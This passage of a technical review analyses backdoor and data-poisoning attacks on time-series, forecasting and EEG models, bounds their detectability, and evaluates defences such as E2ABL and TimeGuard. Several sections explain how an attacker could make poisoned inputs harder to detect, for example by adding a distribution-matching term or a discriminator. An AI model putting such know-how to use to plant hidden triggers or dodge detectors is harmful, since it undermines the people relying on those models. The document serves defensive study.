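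Xiang and colleagues include a useful control, a shift of three standard deviations at the trigger's position. USAD detected it with an AUC of 0.94 on one transformer dataset but only 0.63 on the weather data. Because USAD almost misses so large a shift in the weather data, it cannot show that BadTime's trigger looks normal there. Neither detector checks for repetition. BadTime writes the same 14 values into a variable each time, so a defender who stored past inputs could search for a sequence that recurs exactly.

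Chen and colleagues also check whether the data make physical sense. They report that BackTime and BadTime can produce solar power at night, or wind power that does not match the wind speed, while GridTroj almost never does. They give no counts, but any fixed limit on trigger size can allow physically impossible values. If a solar plant's output has a standard deviation of 2 megawatts, BackTime's limit allows a trigger of 0.4 megawatts at midnight, when the real value is always zero. To prevent this, GridTroj penalizes values outside physical ranges.

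GridTroj is the only one of the four whose training compares distributions. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how similar the members of two sets are to each other, within and between the sets:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here *x* and *x′* come from one set of series, *y* and *y′* come from the other, and the function *k* is high for similar series. For a suitable *k*, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. But Chen and colleagues compare the model's triggered forecasts with the target pattern, so the term makes the attack more accurate but doesn't make the poisoned inputs resemble real data. An attacker could add the same kind of term to compare triggered inputs with genuine ones, which would penalise solar power generated at night as well as subtler mismatches between variables.

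## Can generated samples match the real distribution?

If triggered inputs had exactly the same distribution as clean inputs, no model could treat the two groups differently, and the backdoor would not work. The attack success rate (ASR) therefore sets a minimum distance between the two distributions.

### A limit from the success rate

Let *A* be the set of all inputs that the backdoored model assigns to the target class. A triggered input falls in *A* with a probability equal to ASR. A clean input falls in *A* with some probability *q*, because the model also gives this answer for most genuine members of the target class and, by mistake, for some other inputs. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions cannot be smaller than the gap in their probabilities for any single event, such as falling in *A*, so

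$$\text{TV}(P_{\text{triggered}}, P_{\text{clean}}) \;\ge\; P_{\text{triggered}}(A) - P_{\text{clean}}(A) \;=\; \text{ASR} - q.$$

The two probabilities must cover the same kinds of input, so if ASR leaves out trials from the target class, *q* must too. In the invented laboratory from the background section, the model classified 90% of the right-hand trials as "both feet" with the wave and would classify about 35% that way without it. The distance between the two groups is therefore at least 0.55.

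In Professor X, Liu and colleagues report ASRs of 93.0%, 95.4%, 92.1% and 97.0% for the four target classes with EEGNet on the epilepsy data, an average of 94.4%. Their ASR covers all test trials, so *q* must too. They do not report *q*, but the model assigns every clean trial to exactly one of the four classes, so the four values of *q* add up to 1 and average 0.25. The average of ASR − *q* is therefore 0.69, and the distance must be 0.69 or more for at least one of the four triggers. The calculation does not depend on the poisoning rate. The same method gives an average of 0.75 for EEGNet on motor imagery and 0.52 on the emotion data.

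The total variation (TV) distance between clean and triggered inputs determines how accurately a detector can tell them apart. On an equal mix of the two, the best possible detector is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is about 85% for a distance of 0.69 and 50% for identical distributions. Labeling an input "triggered" whenever the backdoored model outputs the target class achieves this 85%.

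The argument also works for forecasting models, with *A* as the set of inputs whose forecast comes close to the attacker's pattern.

### What the limit leaves open

The distance between two groups of samples can be large even when every individual sample looks real. Suppose an attacker could replace each incoming epilepsy trial with a genuine seizure trial. With four equally common classes and a perfect classifier, ASR would be 100%, *q* would be 25%, and the distance would be 0.75. Every substituted trial would still be a real recording, and only the share of seizures would be unusual. Nobody would notice that if the attacker replaced only a handful of trials.

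The calculation also requires *A*, which a defender usually does not know. The backdoored model does not exist before training, and afterwards the victim has the model but does not know which class is the target or whether there is a backdoor at all. Even a victim who knew the target class would get many false alarms. If one input in 100 carries a trigger, ASR is 94.4% and *q* is 25%, only about 3.7% of the inputs in *A* are triggered.

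In a training set, the clean samples dilute the difference. If a share *ρ* of the samples follows the poisoned distribution and the rest follow the clean one, the distance of the whole mixture from clean data is

$$\text{TV}\big((1-\rho)P_{\text{clean}} + \rho P_{\text{poisoned}},\; P_{\text{clean}}\big) = \rho\,\text{TV}(P_{\text{poisoned}}, P_{\text{clean}}) \le \rho.$$

At a poisoning rate of 10%, the whole training set shifts by at most 0.1. In a large dataset, that shift can still be obvious to someone who knows what to count, but that is hard to work out. If the shift raised the share of samples in *A* from 25% to 32%, the change in 1,000 trials would be about five standard errors.

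For clean-label attacks, the limit is almost uninformative about the training data. Professor X is a clean-label attack, so the figure of 0.69 applies to its triggered inputs and not to its poisoned samples. A poisoned seizure trial keeps the label "seizure", and the model classifies it as a seizure, just as it does an untouched seizure trial. Membership of *A* therefore hardly separates the poisoned samples from clean samples of the same class. Professor X's blending should also create narrow clusters, which are a separate reason to expect the poisoned samples to differ from clean ones.

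Clean-label samples cannot match their class perfectly, however. If they did, the poisoned training set would have the same distribution as a clean one, and training on it would produce the same kind of model. Suppose the attacker fixes the trigger in advance and alters *m* training samples independently. Let *s* be the average ASR of the same triggers on models trained only on clean data, and let *δ* be the distance between a poisoned sample and a clean sample of the same class. The standard rule that distances add up at most linearly over independent samples gives

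$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\text{ASR} - s}{m}.$$

With 50 poisoned samples, an ASR of 90% and a baseline of 35%, the argument only requires *δ* to be at least 0.011. The true distance is probably much larger, because a classifier does not exploit every small difference in its training data. But the argument does not rule out a clean-label attack whose samples are very hard to tell from real ones.

Dirty-label attacks are less able to match the real distribution, because a defender can compare the poisoned samples with genuine samples that carry the same label. A clean model is more useful for this comparison than the backdoored one. If a clean model recognises a share *r* of genuine target-class samples and assigns a share *s* of the poisoned samples to that class, the distance between the two groups is at least *r* − *s*. In the invented laboratory, a clean model would classify 65% of the genuine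 "both feet" trials correctly. If the wave did not affect the model, it would label 35% of the poisoned right-hand trials "both feet", so the distance would be at least 0.30.

This creates a trade-off for the attacker. A low *s* shows that the attack depends on the backdoor, but it also means that the relabelled samples differ from the class they are assigned to. Triggers that also fool clean models raise *s* and bring the samples closer to the target class, but the attack then depends less on the backdoor. Jiang and colleagues don't report *s* for TSBA, so we don't know where it falls between the two.

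### What a discriminator would add

A discriminator would give a generator like TSBA's, which trains without one, a reason to prefer natural-looking triggers. The attacker could train the generator on

$$L = L_{\text{attack}} + \mu\,L_{\text{real}},$$

where *L*_real is high when the discriminator recognises the altered samples as altered, and *μ* sets how much this matters. With *μ* at zero, only attack success counts. With a very large *μ*, the generator does best by adding no trigger at all. In between, it should drop the differences from real data that contribute little to the attack. In the earlier example of a gentle wave and a jagged zigzag with almost equal success, it would choose the wave.

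Some difference between the triggered inputs and real data would remain. For triggered inputs with an ASR of 94.4% and a *q* of 25%, an ideal discriminator would still be right 85% of the time. A GAN is supposed to end with the discriminator right 50% of the time, but if an attack reached 50% and kept its high ASR, that would only show that its discriminator was too weak.

The result would also depend heavily on which real data the discriminator is trained on. If it compares altered right-hand trials with clean right-hand trials, it rewards small or inconspicuous changes. Comparing them with genuine "both feet" trials instead rewards turning one class into the other, which could lead even a model without a backdoor to classify the altered trials as "both feet".

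None of the attacks on time series or EEG described so far is known to train a discriminator. A limited search of the literature up to October 2026 found no other backdoor in this field that clearly does, though one may well exist. The "GAN" label does not reliably indicate that an attack trains a discriminator, since Xiang and colleagues also describe TSBA's triggers as the product of generative adversarial networks.

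Researchers still use trigger generators. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) applies one to motion-sensor recordings of walking and other activities, producing a different trigger for each recording. Part of its evidence that the triggers are subtle is the average size of the change. As with TSBA, this average doesn't show whether the altered recordings as a group resemble real ones.

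Research on emotion recognition suggests how a discriminator could help make edited EEG look real. In *Beyond Mimicking Under-Represented Emotions*, Zhang, Zhong and Liu (2024) aimed to produce more examples of emotions that are rare in existing datasets. Their generator edits a real EEG signal to fit a desired emotion. One discriminator classifies signals as real or edited, and another classifies their emotion. The generator's loss falls when the first classifies an edited signal as real and the second classifies it as the desired emotion. Another term rewards differences between edited signals, because a generator can otherwise produce near-copies.

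After training, Zhang, Zhong and Liu discard every edited signal that the first discriminator rates as fake with more than 50% confidence, and every signal that the second assigns to the wrong emotion. Their method closely resembles a trigger generator, since both edit a real signal until a classifier outputs a chosen label, but their edited signals must also pass a test of realism both during and after training.

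Adding the edited signals to the training data raised accuracy in classifying emotions as pleasant or unpleasant from 94.2% to 96.3% on one dataset. The test segments came from the same recordings as the training segments, so accuracy on new people would probably be lower. The gain shows that the edited signals are useful for training, but it is weaker evidence that they are realistic, because a signal can help a classifier and still be easy to recognise as artificial.

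### Related attacks that train one

The closest related work on time series, *An Adversarial Attack Method for Multivariate Time Series Classification Based on AdvGAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025), attacks trained models with adversarial examples and plants no backdoor. It adapts an existing method, AdvGAN, to series with several variables. A generator produces a change, the attacker adds it to a genuine series, and a discriminator classifies the result as authentic or not. On three public datasets, the researchers report a higher success rate with about the same mean squared difference between altered and original series.

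*VAGUEGAN* (2025) is less closely related to this topic, since it poisons the training images of an image generator instead of a classifier. A discriminator receives the poisoned images alongside clean and generated ones. The paper argues that the discriminator does not detect the poisoned images, and that training therefore gradually builds the hidden alterations into the generator.

The most relevant design comes from image classification. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who labels images for someone else and can change the labels but not the images. The trigger must therefore be a feature that some images already contain, such as a certain background colour. The paper's network, C-InfoGAN, searches for a suitable feature.

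The generator *G* takes an image *x*, its true class, and a code *c* that is either 0 or 1. It learns to produce images with the feature when *c* is 1 and without it when *c* is 0. A discriminator compares the results with real images, which keeps the generator to features that occur naturally. A third network, *Q*, has to guess the code from the generated image. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda L_{\text{info}}, \qquad L_{\text{info}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c \mid G(x,c))\big].$$

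The second term is low when *Q* predicts correctly, so minimising it encourages a feature that is easy to recognise. Because the generator and discriminator also receive the true class, the feature should not depend on what the image shows.

The attacker then uses *Q* to score the real training images and relabels the highest-scoring ones as the target class. Once the victim's model is in use, the attacker can add the feature to any image by passing it through *G* with the code set to 1.

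Across six image datasets, relabelling 0.5% of the images gave an average ASR of 92.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The baseline that Xu and colleagues highlight changed 10% of the labels, reached an ASR of 50.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 8.6 points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the attack still reached an ASR of 90.3% when the attacker could see only a tenth of the training data.

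This is consistent with the limit on triggered inputs. Suppose 2% of real images have the chosen feature and the generator imitates those images perfectly. The distance between triggered images and all real images is 0.98, although nobody could tell a triggered image from a real one with the feature. In practice the imitation is imperfect. Xu and colleagues assume the ideal case for a GAN, in which training has converged and generated images follow the real distribution.

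A natural trigger lowers accuracy on clean images, because those that contain the trigger feature also activate the backdoor and count as errors. Xu and colleagues give this explanation for the accuracy losses of earlier attacks of this type. They keep the loss small by finding a feature that the victim's model can learn from very few examples.

An EEG version might use a trigger such as an eye blink, which appears in only some trials. The poisoned samples would then be unaltered recordings, and only their labels could reveal the poisoning. However, many laboratories remove blinks before training, and it may be hard to find a natural EEG feature that survives preprocessing and carries no information about the task.

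### How realistic is GAN-made EEG?

Outside security research, people have for years trained GANs to generate EEG, usually to enlarge small datasets. Their results give some idea of how well a generator can imitate EEG when realism is the main goal. Generating a whole recording is harder than adding a trigger to a real one, so these GANs' errors do not apply directly to backdoor attacks.

In *YARE-GAN*, Farahzadi, Ansarinia and Kekecs (2025) trained a GAN on about 54 hours of EEG from 203 people at rest. They used eight of the 61 channels, reduced the recordings to 98 values per second and cut them into segments of about five seconds. Their discriminator, called a critic, gives each segment a score instead of a probability. The difference between the average scores of real and generated segments estimates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move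 to become the other.

They compared real and generated EEG on several properties:

- the Hjorth parameters, three numbers that describe a signal's variance, its typical frequency and how much its shape departs from a pure wave
- the shape of the distribution of signal values
- the share of power in each frequency band
- the similarity between channels, as a rough measure of how brain areas vary together

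They summarised the differences with the Fréchet distance. The usual version fits a normal distribution to the features of each dataset and compares the averages *μ* and covariances Σ:

$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

For a single feature, this is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. In the Professor X example, the genuine amplitudes had an average of 4 microvolts and a standard deviation of 2, and the poisoned ones had 4.8 and 0.4. The result is 0.64 + 2.56 = 3.2, mostly because the poisoned amplitudes vary much less than the genuine ones. The measure would therefore be useful for finding such clusters. But it can be zero for two different distributions if they have the same averages and covariances.

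The Fréchet distance fell during training, and the generated spectra and channel similarities looked close to the real ones. The generator learned low frequencies better than high ones. Its errors were largest in the frontal channels, especially in the gamma band, the fastest EEG rhythms. The recordings have 98 values per second and so contain nothing above 49 hertz, which means the test covered only the lower part of the gamma band.

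Farahzadi and colleagues suggest that low frequencies are easier to learn because they are stronger, and that frontal gamma activity is more complex. High-frequency errors are also known to come from the way a generator builds a long signal from a short one. Farahzadi and colleagues filled in the missing points by linear interpolation because earlier work had found that repeating values leaves more artefacts. A trigger generator with the same weakness would make errors at high frequencies, where even a small excess of power stands out in an EEG spectrum.

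The critic scored real segments higher on average than generated ones throughout training, which is the most direct evidence that the two still differ. The real and generated data overlapped on a map that reduced each segment from 4,096 numbers to two, but this is a much weaker test because the map may leave out the differences.

Older studies report few comparable numbers. Of the ten motor-imagery studies in the table by Habashi and colleagues, only two give distances between the distributions of real and generated EEG. Most give the accuracy of a classifier trained with the added generated data. One of the two, by Hartmann's team in 2018, reported a best Fréchet distance of 9.5 and a best sliced Wasserstein distance of 0.078. The sliced Wasserstein distance compares the data along many random directions. Different versions of the network achieved these two results, so the version that looked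 most realistic depended on the measure.

In the other study, from 2021, Yang's team reported a Fréchet distance 11.4 higher for generated EEG than for real EEG, and a sliced Wasserstein distance 0.067 higher. The comparison with real data makes these figures easier to interpret, because two sets of real recordings also differ from each other. But Fréchet distances depend on the features researchers choose, so 9.5 and 11.4 do not show which team's EEG was more realistic. Neither figure shows how accurately a defender could pick out the generated trials.

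These tests can reveal a mismatch between two distributions but can't prove that they match. A detector that is right 70% of the time on an equal mix of real and generated samples shows that the total variation distance is at least 0.4. A detector that does no better than chance may be using the wrong features.

### Altered EEG and identity checks

Some researchers have proposed EEG as a replacement for fingerprints or passwords. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Review on EEG-Based Authentication Technology*, argue that EEG is hard to forge because it comes from each person's neural pathways and recording it takes special equipment. Attacks on EEG authentication systems don't use backdoors, but they show what it takes to deceive a machine with EEG, because they test whether altered or artificial EEG can pass for a particular person's.

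In 2013, Maiorana's team attacked an EEG identity check with hill climbing, which changes an artificial sample step by step and keeps the changes that raise the system's score. In 2024, Yi's team altered EEG to fool neural networks that recognise people, with access to the networks' internal calculations. Tapal and Bagley (2026) tested attackers with less access in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*. Bagley also led the review of brain-computer interface security that describes Professor X.

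Tapal and Bagley's main system summarises a recording by its covariance, meaning the strength of each channel and how the channels vary together. It accepts the recording if the covariance is similar enough to a stored template for the claimed person. They set the threshold so that the system would reject about 10% of genuine attempts.

The attacker starts with someone else's recording and alters it. In one version, the attacker tries eight simple alterations, such as adding noise or mixing channels, and uses the system's answers to learn which works best. In another, the attacker uses a GAN with a real discriminator, training the generator against a substitute for the identity check and the discriminator to recognise altered recordings. Of the work described here, this comes closest to a GAN-based attack on EEG, though it targets a system that has already been trained.

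The table gives the share of impostor recordings that the system accepted, in per cent. Ranges cover several datasets or conditions.

| Task during recording | Unaltered | Simple alterations | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching rapidly flashing images | 10.3–11.1 | 13.5–16.2 | 0.0–2.4 |
| Resting | 81.2–89.6 | 76.0–85.7 | 80.2–88.3 |
| Imagining hand movements | 0.0–7.4 | 0.0–5.4 | 1.0–11.4 |

For resting EEG, the system accepted more than 80% of other people's recordings without any alteration (first column), and altering them made acceptance slightly less likely, so the high figures don't show a successful attack. With flashing images, the simple alterations raised acceptance by 3 and 5 percentage points on the two datasets, while the GAN lowered it. Against a different type of classifier, however, the GAN reached 19 to 20% on the same task and the simple alterations only about 1%, so the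 ranking of the methods depends on the system under attack.

EEG of imagined movement was the hardest to forge. On one of the two datasets, the GAN succeeded 11.4% of the time. Most of those successes came from six of the 20 people, and the GAN never succeeded for 10 of the others.

The limit for backdoors also applies here, with acceptance in place of the target class. If altering impostor recordings raises their acceptance rate by 5 percentage points, the altered and unaltered recordings differ by a total variation distance of at least 0.05. This minimum is much lower than the 0.69 for Professor X, so a small gain could come from very small changes.

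EEG can also pass the check without being realistic. Covariance ignores the order of the time points, so shuffling them in the same way for every channel would not change a recording's score. Tapal and Bagley also filtered out everything above 30 hertz, or above 10 hertz for the flashing images, so high-frequency errors like those in Farahzadi and colleagues' generated EEG would not have counted against a forgery.

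The GAN's discriminator could hardly recognise the altered recordings, with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Tapal and Bagley warn that this doesn't prove the alterations are undetectable, because the generator was trained to defeat this particular discriminator. A fairer test would be to train a new detector after the generator is finished, which they leave to future work.

They also tried other people's EEG recorded during a different task from the one the system had learned. Systems based on resting EEG still accepted 46% of these recordings, while those based on imagined movement accepted none. Tapal and Bagley attribute the 46% to the recordings themselves, since altering them did not raise acceptance, so genuine EEG from the wrong person was enough to defeat the resting-EEG systems.

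## What defenders can detect

Victims of TSBA-B, Professor X and BackTime can inspect the training data, the training process, the finished model and the inputs it receives in use. Victims of TSBA-A, FreqBack and BadTime can inspect only the finished model and its inputs.

### The training data

*TimeGuard*, published in 2026, contains the widest test of defences on forecasting models. Three of its thirteen borrowed defences filter the training data: Spectral Signatures and two newer methods, TED and TED++, which track how a model represents a sample from layer to layer. Attack error is the gap between the triggered forecast and the attacker's pattern, so a defender wants it to be high. On PEMS03, which holds traffic counts from 358 sensors, BackTime's attack error was 14.2 without a defence and between 14.0 and 15.2 with the filters, so the filters gave almost no protection.

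The researchers attribute the missed detections to the filters, which check all 358 sensors in a window together, while BackTime alters only 30% of them, or about 107. When the researchers compared windows of weather data one variable at a time, the poisoned windows stood out because they were unusually similar to each other.

A similar check on one electrode at a time might find the narrow clusters that Professor X's blending should produce. However, these tests cover only traffic, weather and electricity transformer data, not EEG.

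Label review could expose TSBA's relabelled samples, but only if the reviewer can establish the true labels. Nobody can reliably tell from an EEG plot whether a person imagined moving the left hand or the right. The laboratory that recorded the data could compare the labels with its log of the prompts it showed, but someone who downloads a public dataset may not have that log.

Routine filtering is a weak defence, because the narrow period pulse passes through the usual motor-imagery filter and Professor X spreads its trigger over many frequencies. Artefact removal might work better against some triggers. Many laboratories use independent component analysis to split a recording into sources, each with a fixed pattern of strengths across the scalp, and then delete those that look like blinks or muscle activity. A pulse with the same relative strengths in every trial would tend to end up in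 one source, where its waveform would look artificial. TSBA's universal generator makes a separate trigger for each channel, so its changes would probably spread across many sources. These predictions follow from how the method works and still need testing.

### Training a clean model on poisoned data

A defender who trains the model can track how quickly it learns each sample. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a defence for images, relies on the model's error falling fastest on poisoned samples, because a strong trigger is easier to learn than the real task. Early in training, the defender sets aside the 1% of samples with the lowest error, then trains the model to get them wrong.

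*End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* presents a successor, E2ABL, from the team that built TSBA. It attaches a second, small classifier to the early layers of the network. This "second head" has too little capacity to learn the real task well, but enough to learn a trigger. It first trains alone on the whole dataset for two passes. The defender then scores each sample by how its error *L* changes from one pass to the next:

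$$\Delta\ell = \sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{L_i - L_{i-1}}{(i-1)^2}.$$

The denominator gives early changes the most weight. For example, a poisoned sample whose error falls from 2.3 to 0.3 and then 0.1 would score −2.05, while an ordinary sample whose error falls from 2.3 to 1.8 and then 1.4 would score −0.6. The poisoned sample would therefore look far more suspicious.

After every pass, the 20% of samples with the steepest falls become suspects and train only the second head. The rest train the main classifier. The defender assumes the attacker's target is the class that the second head predicts most often for the top 1% of suspects. Those samples then return to the main classifier's training data, relabeled with the most likely class other than the target. When training ends, the defender discards the second head.

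The team tested E2ABL on spoken digits, heartbeats and gestures, with a 10% poisoning rate and a large network, ResNet-34. The attacks were TSBA-B and two versions of TimeTrojan, one using a gradient method (FGSM) and the other an evolutionary search (DE). The table shows percentages averaged across the three datasets.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, ABL | ASR, E2ABL | CA, no defence | CA, E2ABL |
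|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeTrojan-FGSM | 82.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 80.5 | 90.8 |
| TimeTrojan-DE | 97.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 77.9 | 90.0 |
| TSBA-B | 96.8 | 16.8 | 13.4 | 90.4 | 88.5 |

E2ABL removed nearly all of TimeTrojan's effect and most of TSBA-B's. The older ABL reduced the attack success rate almost as much but lowered accuracy more. TimeTrojan was also easy to suspect without a detector, because it lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 points from the 92.8% average of models trained on clean data.

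TSBA-B still had an ASR of 17% on the spoken digits, 9% on the heartbeats and 15% on the gestures, possibly because the second head missed some poisoned samples. The team measured how well this head separates samples on images only, where it caught every sample with a simple patch but only 94.4% of those from an attack that, like TSBA, varies its trigger. They also found that fewer than five missed samples noticeably raised ASR. TSBA's triggers may also work partly on clean models, in which case removing the backdoor would not bring ASR to zero.

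E2ABL needs no clean data, and on unpoisoned time series it changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so a defender could use it routinely. Its assumptions fit some attacks better than others:

- It assumes that fewer than 20% of the samples are poisoned. FreqBack poisons 50%, although its attacker controls training and would not run the defence anyway.
- It looks for one target class, while Professor X plants a backdoor for every class.
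- It needs a reasonably large dataset. In a training set of 36 series, such as BirdChicken's, the top 1% is less than one series.

Clean labels alone do not defeat the E2ABL defence. On small photographs, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) of two clean-label attacks to below 0.3%. It assigned a wrong class to every sample it relabelled, but this still broke the link between the trigger and the target.

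E2ABL might work well on EEG, because ordinary EEG is hard to learn and the model should learn a steady trigger noticeably faster. However, the method has no component specific to time series, and the experiments included no EEG.

A later defence, in TrojanTime, makes the model unlearn suspect samples after training. *TimeGuard* also cites a 2025 competition on forecasting models for space operations, where competitors had to detect and reconstruct fixed triggers. They had clean data and clean models of the same design, which a victim would rarely have. TrojanScope, a related detector for forecasting models, appeared in 2026 as a conference submission that its developers withdrew.

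### TimeGuard's separate pools

ABL works on classifiers but not on forecasting models. Against BackTime on the traffic data, it left the attack error almost unchanged at 14.5. The target pattern is close to the real values, so the model's error on poisoned windows soon matches its error on clean ones, and ABL can no longer distinguish them by how fast the model learns them.

The TimeGuard defence keeps a separate pool of trusted windows for each variable, so if an attacker has poisoned one traffic sensor, the model can still learn from the others during the same period. TimeGuard uses two tests to select the initial pool.

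For the reverse test, the defender trains a model to predict the past from the future, then keeps the 20% of windows with the lowest error. BackTime trains a model to predict a pattern after a trigger, but different triggers can precede the same pattern, so the reverse model should do badly on poisoned windows. This reasoning applies better to BackTime's varying triggers than to a fixed trigger, which a reverse model could learn to predict from the pattern.

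The similarity test measures how far a window *x*ᵢ lies from its *K* nearest neighbours:

$$S(x_i) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j \in N_K(i)} \big(1 - r(x_i, x_j)\big).$$

Here *r* is a correlation that gives most weight to the time steps around the boundary between input and forecast, where BackTime puts its trigger and pattern. A low score means a window has close copies elsewhere in the data. The defender keeps the 20% with the highest scores, then takes only the windows that pass both tests. If the tests were independent, 4% of the windows would pass both.

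The model trains on this small pool for 10 passes, then for 90 more as the pool grows. To grow the pool, the defender shortlists the windows with the highest similarity-test scores and adds the shortlisted windows with the lowest forecasting error, up to half of the data. The shortlist keeps out poisoned windows that the model can easily predict.

The researchers tested TimeGuard against BackTime, a fixed random trigger, and a forecasting version of FreqBack that uses one optimised trigger for all inputs. They also built an adaptive attack by training a version of BackTime to pass the reverse test and make its poisoned windows less alike. The table shows errors on the traffic data, averaged over three forecasting models. PDB, the strongest of the borrowed defences, requires the defender to plant a protective backdoor and have some clean data.

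| Attack | Clean error, no defence | Clean error, TimeGuard | Attack error, no defence | Attack error, PDB | Attack error, TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random trigger | 17.6 | 17.9 | 17.8 | 54.7 | 104.7 |
| Adapted FreqBack | 17.6 | 17.6 | 14.7 | 26.0 | 57.8 |
| BackTime | 17.6 | 18.0 | 14.2 | 22.4 | 39.3 |
| Adaptive BackTime | 18.8 | 18.4 | 15.3 | – | 30.6 |

TimeGuard moved the forecasts much further from the attacker's pattern than PDB did, while barely worsening forecasts on clean inputs. BackTime's generated triggers were harder to counter than the fixed trigger. Training with TimeGuard took about 1.6 times as long as usual.

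The attack error measures only how far the forecast is from the attacker's pattern, so a defence can raise it while the forecast remains badly wrong. The error between the triggered forecast and the real future would show whether the model had recovered. The main results also omit the attack error of a model trained on clean data, which is the level a complete repair should reach.

Results on the other datasets were mixed. On weather data, TimeGuard raised BackTime's attack error from 15.9 to 66.5. On transformer data, it raised the attack error only from 0.81 to 1.44, about the same as PDB, while the clean error grew by 14%. The claim in the paper's summary that clean performance stays within 5% holds for the traffic data but not for the transformer data.

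With the full TimeGuard method, BackTime's attack error was 39.3. When TimeGuard used one pool for all variables, it stopped working and the error fell back to 14.9. Removing the similarity rule from the growing pool lowered the error to 22.9. Removing both tests from the first stage lowered it only to 38.6, so these tests contribute less than the researchers suggest.

TimeGuard supports its similarity test with a theorem that treats the forecasting model as a weighted average of similar training windows. The theorem sets an upper limit on the attacker's error, and this limit shrinks as the poisoned windows cluster more tightly around a triggered input. This proves that a tight cluster helps the attacker, but not that an attack without one must fail. The adaptive attack, for example, made the poisoned windows less alike, lost only a little effectiveness, and weakened TimeGuard's protection.

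### Why surviving a repair is weak evidence

A backdoor can survive a defense even when its trigger is easy to see, so survival is not a good test of stealthiness. Papers on new attacks often use it as one, reporting that the backdoor survived Neural Cleanse or Fine-Pruning. In *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, the BadNets attack put a visible checkerboard patch in the corner of each photograph. After Fine-Pruning, it still had an ASR of 99.9% on one image dataset and 99.4% on another.

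*TimeGuard* provides a similar control for forecasting. The crudest attack it tests, a fixed random trigger, withstood most of the borrowed defences. The attack error rose from 17.8 without a defence to 18.4 after Spectral Signatures and 19.1 after ABL. BackTime's resistance to the same methods is therefore little evidence of how well its generator hides the trigger.

Neural Cleanse looks for one small change, so it may miss generated triggers that vary between inputs and cover the whole series, even if each trigger is easy to see. A forecasting model has no classes to search through, and TimeGuard leaves out defences that depend on them.

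A low ASR for the known trigger doesn't prove that a defence has removed the backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that different triggers could still activate a backdoor in image classifiers more than 90% of the time after defences had reduced the original trigger's ASR to chance.

### Checking inputs in use

Defenders have a last chance to detect an attack when the model receives an input. TimeGuard adapted three detectors to forecasting. STRIP mixes each input with others, TeCo corrupts it in several ways, and IBD-PSC scales the model's parameters. All three then compare the predictions. The table gives the range of AUC (0.5 is guessing) over the traffic, weather and transformer data, and the time needed to process 200 inputs.

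| Detector | AUC, fixed random trigger | AUC, BackTime | Seconds for 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.30–0.52 | 0.48–0.50 | 198–278 |
| TeCo | 0.56–0.61 | 0.48–0.55 | 25–38 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.32–0.38 | 0.39–0.49 | 10 |

None of the detectors caught BackTime reliably. For the fixed trigger, an AUC of 0.32 means that the detector usually scores clean inputs as more suspicious than triggered ones, so reversing its score would give 0.68. IBD-PSC was below 0.4 on all three datasets, which suggests that the fixed trigger measurably changes the model's behaviour, but in the opposite direction from the change IBD-PSC was designed to detect in image classifiers. A defender would need to establish the direction before relying on the detector.

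These detectors seem fast enough for live traffic forecasting, though the researchers consider them too slow. Even STRIP needs at most 1.4 seconds per input, and the traffic sensors report every five minutes. The delay would matter much more for a brain-computer interface that has to respond to trials lasting one or two seconds.

### Traces in the input, the features and the parameters

If surviving a defence is a poor measure of stealthiness, researchers need to measure the traces directly. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, did this for ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers. They call a measurable difference between clean and backdoored behaviour a footprint, and look for footprints in three spaces:

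- Input space covers the change to the image. Ten metrics measure the size of the change in pixels or estimate how different the two images look.
- Feature space covers the model's internal representations. Three metrics measure whether triggered samples form separate groups there.
- Parameter space covers the model itself. Three metrics measure whether a few of its channels react strongly to the trigger, strongly affect the output, or both.

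The attacks ranged from BadNets to one that edits a finished model without poisoned data. The main comparison included 76 backdoored models across four image datasets and different poisoning rates. Tajalli and colleagues ranked these models by each metric and calculated the correlations between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated, and a negative value means that they tend to run in opposite orders. The table averages the correlations within each dataset.

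| Metrics compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Input with input | 0.69 |
| Feature with feature | 0.61 |
| Parameter with parameter | 0.50 |
| Feature with parameter | 0.42 |
| Input with feature | −0.09 |
| Input with parameter | −0.28 |

Defenders can therefore infer almost nothing from a trigger's small size about whether the triggered samples stand out inside the model. Attacks with smaller visible changes also tended to leave slightly larger traces in the model's parameters. BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colour levels, had the smallest footprint in input space. Adap-Patch, designed to keep poisoned and clean samples from forming separate groups, had the smallest in feature space, and Grond, designed to spread the backdoor through the model, had the smallest in parameter space.

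A small footprint can also mean the attack failed. When BppAttack poisoned 0.3% of one dataset, a feature-space metric fell from 1.34 to 0.04, but ASR also fell, from 74% to 1%. Tajalli and colleagues repeated their comparison without the models below 60% ASR, and the same three attacks ranked best. Only two Adap-Patch models remained, so its ranking is less certain.

Trigger size can also differ between the poisoned training samples and the triggered inputs. On three of the four datasets, the Narcissus attack used a trigger three times as strong in the triggered inputs as in the training samples. When an attacker only supplies data, a single figure for trigger size may therefore describe either the samples the victim can inspect before training or the inputs that arrive later, but not both.

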